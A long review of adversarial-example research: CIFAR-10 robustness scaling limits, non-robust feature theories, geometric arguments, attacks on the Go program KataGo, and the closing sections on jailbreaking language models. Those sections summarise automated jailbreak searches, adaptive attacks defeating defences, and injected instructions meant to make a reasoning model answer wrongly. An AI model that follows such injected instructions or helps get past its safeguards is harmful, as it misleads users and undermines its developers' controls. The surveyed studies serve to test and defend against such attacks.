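Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why robustness on such a small problem was still unsolved when the best clean accuracy was about 100%. Their network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with the 87.3% and 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. Over those seven years, better methods, larger networks and more data improved both kinds of accuracy.

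Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far this could continue. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images from several image generators. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which has the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms towards zero but don't reduce E.

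The formulas made useful predictions within the range of the experiments. They implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used and had been trained on too few images. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. They put human performance at about the same level and estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by almost a factor of a billion. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, and a more efficient method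 could completely change the amount of computation needed. Still, the estimate is discouraging for attempts to improve robustness by scaling up current methods, and it shows that adding data is not a practical solution on its own.

### Attacked images that also fool people

The limit near 90% might have come from a flaw in the formula or in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the people agreed with the original label for about 64% of these images, and GPT-4 agreed for 44%. All three people did much better on the unaltered versions, so the attack caused most of their mistakes.

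They classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few participants recognised the labelled object. Some of these images no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, so the network and most participants gave the same wrong answer.

If the participants would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The network trails people by about 17 percentage points either way.

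The human figure is a rough estimate, because it rests on three members of the research team and nobody checked whether they would classify all the other images correctly. Its close match with the formula's limit may be partly luck. But the invalid images are strong evidence of a problem with the test. Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if no change within the budget alters what the image shows. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of eight grey levels sometimes does, so a network that classified those images as people do would be marked wrong.

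This also weakens the argument from distances between classes, because the photographs in a dataset can be far apart even when the classes, as people see them, are close. Yang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels and found that any two differ by at least 54 grey levels in at least one pixel. Yet an attacker can make people see some of these photographs as another class by changing each pixel by at most eight levels.

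Earlier experiments had found that adversarial images can fool people too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2018 work by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, among them Goodfellow and Kurakin, in which images made to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when people had limited time to look. A 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues found that small L2 changes to detailed photographs could mislead people, and did so more easily if the attacked network had been robustly trained. Extra time to look may not help people with images made to fool robust networks.

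Prach and Lampert treat human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier is possible. The experiments on people complicate that proof, since nobody knows how robust people are in the worst case. An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a person's, so researchers test people with images designed to fool networks. Like any test that uses only known attacks, this gives an upper bound on their robustness. People are still far harder to fool than ordinary networks.

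### How much of the conflict is proven

Mathematicians can prove a permanent conflict between accuracy and robustness only for tasks like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where clean inputs of one class can look like attacked inputs of another. Schmidt and colleagues, and Prach and Lampert, also proved their results, but those concern a shortage of data, which enough examples would fix. Nobody has proved either kind of result for photographs.

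On photographs, adversarially trained networks have almost always scored lower on clean images than the best ordinary networks. The size of that loss depends heavily on the method and the data. On CIFAR-10, it was about eight percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' network and about six for the 2024 record holder, which withstood far more attacks. It is unknown how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable. Some of the gap in robust accuracy comes from invalid images, and better training would not remove that part.

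## Later theories of what high accuracy had rested on, 2018 to 2026

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary classifier gets its high score by averaging thousands of weakly predictive features, which an attacker can easily reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photographs contain similar features. If so, image networks got part of their test scores from real patterns that people do not notice, and adversarial examples work by reversing those patterns.

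They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0,

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if

average of [smallest y·f(x + r) over all permitted changes r] > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label with a tiny change to the image. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so it favours a cat's ears over a faint texture only if the ears predict better.

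### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly everything a person can see is misleading:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is the next label in a fixed order, so every cat gets the target "deer".
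3. Alter the image slightly until the network gives it the target label. The change has an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly.
4. Store the altered image with the target label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, allowing a larger change. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on the ordinary test images.

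| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible objects in that training set would label cats "deer" and score close to zero. When the researchers also shifted every test label by one class, making "deer" the right answer for a cat, the CIFAR-10 network scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the tiny changes than on the visible objects.

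The control experiment used an adversarially trained network, which should rely on few non-robust features, to make the changes. The new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so this time it had learned from the visible objects.

The experiment shows that a network can score far above chance using only non-robust features. It does not show how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy comes from them, because a network that can use both robust and non-robust features may combine them in any proportion.

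### Robustness from the data alone

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The altered image should contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses and little else that predicts the label. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, then repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

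| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it withstood about half of the attacks at the smaller budget. For a version that started from random noise instead of other photographs, attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not push accuracy at that budget below 48%. Ordinary training therefore does not always produce a fragile network, and the data must be part of the cause. However, the robustness was derived from another network, which had to be trained to be robust before the images could be made.

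A simple calculation shows how robust training changes the weight that a classifier gives to a fragile feature. Suppose an input has two measurements. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1, and is right 84% of the time. The second averages only +0.02 or −0.02, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it is right 98% of the time. The best classifier divides each average by its variance and uses the sign of

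(first measurement) + 200 × (second measurement).

For an input labelled +1, this score averages 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers the second measurement by 0.04 brings the average down to −3. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, robust training acts as if every measurement varied more than it does. Adding 0.1 to both variances changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.2, so the same attack lowers the score by only 0.008.

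Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also relied on a direction in which the data barely varies, but in their example that direction contains no information about the label. The relabelling experiment distinguishes the two ideas, because a network trained on changes along such a direction would learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary images.

Non-robust features also explain transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had linked to the data without saying how. Two networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar fragile patterns, so reversing a pattern can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the "next label" images made with the ResNet-50 design. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

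### Replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published the results as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two of the researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each independently reproduced the relabelling experiment.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the tiny changes also carried traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, which is too little to reverse it. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, so a shift of 0.1 towards each target creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. With random targets it scored 23.5% on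 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so leakage explains part of the 63.3% originally reported for that dataset. (Goh compares his score with 88%, which appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) With the "next label" targets the classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with those targets.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images, with the first network's wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace's explanation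 is that a trained network's mistakes contain information about the network that a second network can recover.

Ilyas and colleagues accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but say that the second network recovers the first one's features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. The association would help on new images only if frogs really did tend to appear on green backgrounds.

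The most important reply was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. A pattern that all the networks use would fool the ten as well, so the attack has to exploit quirks of its target. He then repeated the "next label" experiment. The last two columns of the table show how well a new network trained on the altered images classified ordinary test images.

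| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes to the images fooled the target network almost every time, but they hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. The same network can therefore have some adversarial examples that contain useful features and others that don't. In his L-infinity version of the standard experiment, the new network also learned more from the visible objects than from the changes, so the preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues reported depends on the details of the attack.

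He also constructed a task in which the data has no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Early in training, a network learns a classifier that withstands very large changes to the images. If training continues until the network has memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel fools it on almost every test image.

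In their response, Ilyas and colleagues say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not remove the problem. The evidence supports this claim well, though it is narrower than the one in their title. Their formal definition of useful, non-robust features is weaker than their experiments. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs such a feature by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition allows this, but point out that a network trained on changes to such a mixture would fail the ordinary test, and theirs did not.

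### Whether people can see the features

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether these features are artifacts or real properties of objects, and mentions the possibility that people miss them only because human vision is less acute. It also cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give each adversarial image and did much better than chance on most of them.

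In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues found that some of the patterns become visible after averaging. They used 270 different networks to attack each of 200 ImageNet photographs, then averaged the changes to each photograph. A change made with one network looks like static, but the average often looked like a faint negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged changes from one of the attacks picked the right label out of 20 about 81% of the time.

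These attacks aimed only to make the network wrong, not to make it choose a particular label. The averaged change apparently works by lowering the contrast of the parts that identify the object. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the change inside the object's outline, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. Keeping only the part outside the outline lowered it to between 61% and 69%. So at least some adversarial changes act on the features that people use, and the line between those features and fragile ones is less sharp than the original paper suggests.

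### Errors that geometry puts close by

Other researchers looked for a cause that did not depend on what photographs contain. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied the task of distinguishing points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, where most points lie close to a misclassified point even when the error rate is very small.

In high dimensions, a classifier can have a low error rate and still make errors close to a typical point. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point's position along any line through the centre has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere and all its errors lie in a single round cap, the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. A typical point is therefore only about 0.10 from the cap, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error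 rate to one in a million doubles the distance to the cap to about 0.21. Scattering the errors would bring them closer, because a single cap keeps them as far away as possible.

Any classifier on the sphere therefore has errors near almost every input, as the classifier with 1,000 strips does, unless its error rate is extremely small.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to a broad family of distributions in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Their proof assumes a limit on how densely the images of a class can be packed, and real photographs may well exceed it. Prach and Lampert's experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that they do, since 512 of the 3,072 patterns accounted for about 98% of the variation. Ilyas and colleagues object more directly that researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, so geometry cannot be the full reason that ordinary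 networks are so much more fragile.

The most recent proof concerns the networks themselves. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider convolutional networks with two labels and random weights, before any training. The network outputs a number whose sign is the label. They show that, with high probability, three things hold for a given input:

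- The output is no larger than some constant a, ignoring its sign.
- The gradient has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The output therefore changes by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3 along a path of length 2a/C that follows the gradient. This is more than a, so the sign flips. A single gradient step is enough, though proving this takes a longer argument. The distance is on the order of the image's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values.

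For a photograph with d = 150,528 values, 1/√d is 0.26%. DeepFool fooled two trained ImageNet networks with changes of 0.19% and 0.27%. The match is partly luck, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests that trained networks may be about as fragile as random ones. If so, the theory of non-robust features is incomplete, since a network with random weights has learned no features. The theorem does not show that training preserves the fragility, and it applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth units, so it does not cover networks like AlexNet.

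### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of images to which a trained network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. To collect examples from this set, they started with images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough.

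Their main measure is the participation ratio. If the examples have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along their main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction holds 80% of the total variance.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. For a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the images it confidently assigned to a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring examples, gives at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for natural ones. The paper contrasts the 3,060 with the 20, which come from different measures, but the gap is large on both.

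The result also holds for larger images and a different kind of network. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of random letters gave a similar figure. All the examples looked like static to people, as did the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

If a class fills nearly every direction of image space, some member of it should lie close to any image. In a simplified model where the class is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Even this drop is too small to explain adversarial examples, because a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while changing every pixel by eight grey levels moves an image only 1.7.

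Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have classes with fewer dimensions, and that noise images would lie further from those classes. Both correlations were clear across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. The participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still about 25 times that of natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the fewest dimensions produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from pure noise.

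The correlations fit the theory, but they do not show that high dimension causes fragility. Nobody had trained these networks specifically to have low-dimensional classes, and adversarial training may lower dimension and raise robustness separately. The way dimension was measured also ties it to fragility. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to make the network confidently label any noise image a "cat", the collected examples will vary in nearly every direction too. In that case, the high participation ratio only reflects how easily the network is fooled.

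The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. Images above the threshold are therefore unusually clear cases for a robust network but fairly routine ones for an ordinary network. A stronger test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional classes, without adversarial training, and check whether they become more robust.

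### Errors in noise and the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Nic Ford and colleagues linked the distance to the nearest error with how often a network fails when someone adds random noise. This qualified what the discovery of adversarial examples had seemed to show, that nothing about the worst case can be inferred from average error.

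For a flat boundary, the formula from randomised smoothing gives the distance to the nearest error as σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), where μ is the error rate under noise with standard deviation σ.

A network can correctly label 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph and still misclassify an image almost identical to the original. For a photograph with 150,528 values and noise of σ = 0.1 (about 25 grey levels, which is easy to see), the nearest error is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 away. Spread evenly over the photograph, that distance is less than a sixth of a grey level per value.

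If a network's decision boundary is flat, the network would have to misclassify fewer than one in 10⁵¹ noisy copies of an image for the boundary to lie farther away than a change of one grey level in every pixel. No one could measure a rate that low, so any such network with a measurable error rate in noise must have errors much closer to the image than that.

On this account, people misread useful evidence in the old noise tests. A 1% failure rate sounded reassuring but implied that errors were very close to the clean images. The formula assumes a flat boundary, and isolated strips of error like those in the first section could lie much closer than it predicts. It also requires the error rate in noise, so accuracy on clean images alone does not give the distance. Ilyas and colleagues add that the link does not explain why networks fail in noise. Their own theory offers a reason, since noise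 should obscure the faint features that networks rely on before it hides an object's shape.

### Failures on ordinary variation

Networks also fail on changes that nobody designed to fool them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection methods as closely as they could. ImageNet networks scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Networks that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one, so the old scores ranked the networks well but overstated their accuracy on new images.

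Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks trained on seemingly wrong labels on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with "next label" targets, higher than expected from their original scores. Non-robust features therefore still helped classify newly collected images, so they are unlikely to be peculiarities of one test set.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich tested networks on ImageNet photographs with common corruptions, such as blur, fog and digital compression, at several levels of severity. Accuracy dropped sharply, although people can recognise most of the images. In the *Distill* discussion, Hendrycks and Gilmer argue that adversarial examples are an extreme case of this wider problem, in which networks rely on superficial patterns that predict the label only in images from the same source as the training data. They point to networks trained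 and tested on ImageNet photographs reduced to their finest detail. The images look plain grey to people, but the networks got about 50% of them right.

Adversarial training does not solve the wider problem and can make parts of it worse. It improves resistance to fine-grained disturbances, but in one comparison it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Robustness to small pixel changes is therefore a poor measure of general reliability.

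In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named a related problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained image networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training, and found that networks with nearly equal test scores could differ more in their scores on corrupted images. The test score would therefore give a developer almost no help in choosing among these networks for use in fog or blur.

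### What the scores had been measuring

According to Ilyas and colleagues, a test score accurately measures how much predictive information a network has extracted from the data, but people wrongly assumed that the network used the same information they do. In the geometric theories, the score measures how much of the data a network gets wrong, and in high dimensions even a small amount of error lies close to nearly every input. Ford and colleagues treat accuracy on noisy inputs as an indirect measure of the distance to the nearest error. Underspecification means that many different networks can get the same test score, so the score doesn't show which of them a developer has.

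These theories mostly answer different questions, so several can be right at once. The theory of non-robust features has the best experimental support, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the data and the networks' behaviour changed as predicted. The geometric proofs are certain but apply to idealised data or untrained networks, and Salvatore and colleagues' evidence from trained networks is so far a correlation. Nakkiran's examples show that non-robust features are not the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead places the cause inside the network, in superposition, by which networks are thought to store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap.

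The theories disagree most about what would make a network robust. If adversarial examples are caused by bugs, better training should remove the problem and might also raise test accuracy. If they instead arise because networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, a robust network has to give up some of the information that made it accurate on the test.

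## The same pattern in Go programs and language models, 2022 to 2026

Image classifiers still make mistakes that people would not, so their fragility might come from limited ability and disappear in a capable enough system. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because the best Go programs play far better than any person. They learn by playing against themselves, so throughout training they face an opponent that is trying to win. Idealised versions of this self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Attackers also have little freedom because they can only make legal moves.

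In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then explores how the game might continue. Its length is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues estimate, it is much stronger than the best human players.

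### An opponent trained to beat one program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they gave their attack no access to its weights or gradients. They trained an opponent as follows:

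1. Start with a network with random weights and have it play against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. Before each of its moves, search ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the new network only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search for longer.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after using only 0.13% of the computation that went into training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing, which let the opponent end the game while ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

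They then trained a second opponent against the repaired program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken. This opponent found a different weakness, which the original program also had. The table gives its results against the original.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
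| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching longer helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end home hardware.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the winning strategy. The opponent forms a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring, slowly closes in and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

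### Why amateurs beat the opponent and can copy it

The opponent that beats KataGo loses to most amateurs. It learned to exploit one program's blind spot without becoming good at Go, and even a novice can learn to defend a ring of stones. Since KataGo beats professionals, the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such circles should become rare in games like Go as players improve.

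A rating based on games against ordinary players is the Go equivalent of held-out accuracy. KataGo's rating accurately reflected its strength in those games, but neither the rating nor years of public use revealed the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had analysed games with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness.

People can use the strategy without a computer's help. An expert player on the team learned it from records of the trained opponent's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The trained opponent itself did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games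 against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is still striking for a player that loses to amateurs.

The ring positions look noticeably different from ordinary ones to a person. The attack is more like the turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle than like the panda. Both failures persist when circumstances change, and people looking at the same position or object have no trouble with it.

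### Repairs to KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

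In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own, training new opponents against each. The table shows how one opponent did against each repaired program.

| Repair | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
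| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponent in the first row did worse when KataGo searched for longer. It won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. Another opponent exploited a new weakness in the same network. It got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented KataGo from recapturing. This opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play.

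The second repair was a form of adversarial training. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each opponent it trained against, but the next opponent usually found a ring that beat it. A separate opponent, trained only against the final version and with less than 5% of the computation used for KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repair had made attacks harder.

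The third repair tested a suggestion by KataGo's main developer that the program's convolutional network might learn to judge whether stones are safe using only their immediate surroundings, and so misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that never tries to build such a trap when playing itself gets no practice at escaping one.

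Go has no perturbation budget, so Tseng and colleagues measured robustness in other ways, including how much computation it took to train a winning opponent and whether the program still made game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The repairs generally raised the computation needed, but every repaired program still made such blunders. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one did not reliably teach KataGo to handle the next. As with the broken image defences, stopping a fixed attack took little computation, but stopping an attacker who could adapt was much harder. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

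### Language models that usually refuse

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train chatbots further, often on people's ratings of their answers, to be helpful but refuse harmful requests. In 2023 they tested this behavior almost entirely with prompts that people had written. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether such models would still behave well if someone searched for inputs that made them fail.

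Carlini and colleagues first tried two published search methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid abusive language, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. That could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the methods were weak. To find out which, they tested the methods on problems known to have solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a particular unlikely word, then checked whether the search methods could find such inputs. The better method failed on almost 90% of these problems, so its low success rate against Vicuna was very weak evidence of safety.

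Chatbots that also accept images were easy to attack, because a search can adjust pixels gradually. Carlini and colleagues made every such model they tested produce abusive text every time. They conjectured that better searches over text would defeat text-only chatbots too. In July 2023, a month after their paper, Andy Zou and colleagues reported searches that did this, and the results transferred from one model to another. The models had mostly passed ordinary safety tests, which had correctly measured how they answered ordinary harmful requests.

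Defences followed, but Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defences for language models.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a similar assessment in *Position*. They accept that newer large language models (LLMs) may generally be harder to attack, but say that most can still produce harmful text under attack and that worst-case security has barely improved. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Two of the four writers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at the AI developer Anthropic.

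### More computation before answering

One of the more hopeful results comes from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied the company's o1-preview and o1-mini, which are reasoning models that generate intermediate text before they answer. They had the models reason for longer but did not train them against the attacks.

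In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker had put text meant to make the model give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attack fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. When the target answer was seven times the correct one, the success rate first rose, probably because a model that did very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's instructions either. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages to zero in most settings.

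Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, then tested each level with the 80 attacks that had succeeded at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
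| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the testers still found all 20 attacks at every level. Longer reasoning made attacks harder to find but did not prevent them. Extra search had a similar effect on KataGo.

There were clearer exceptions too. When a request was only arguably harmful, an automated attacker could rephrase it and succeed within a few attempts at any level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, since some of the answers counted as successes may not have broken OpenAI's rules. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. At most levels, attacks succeeded more often when the model had reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

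Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on altered images, but researchers had made those images to fool Google's chatbot Bard. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the OpenAI model would handle images designed to fool it.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If an attacker could access it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each step had an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 10% over 10 steps and 87% over 200.

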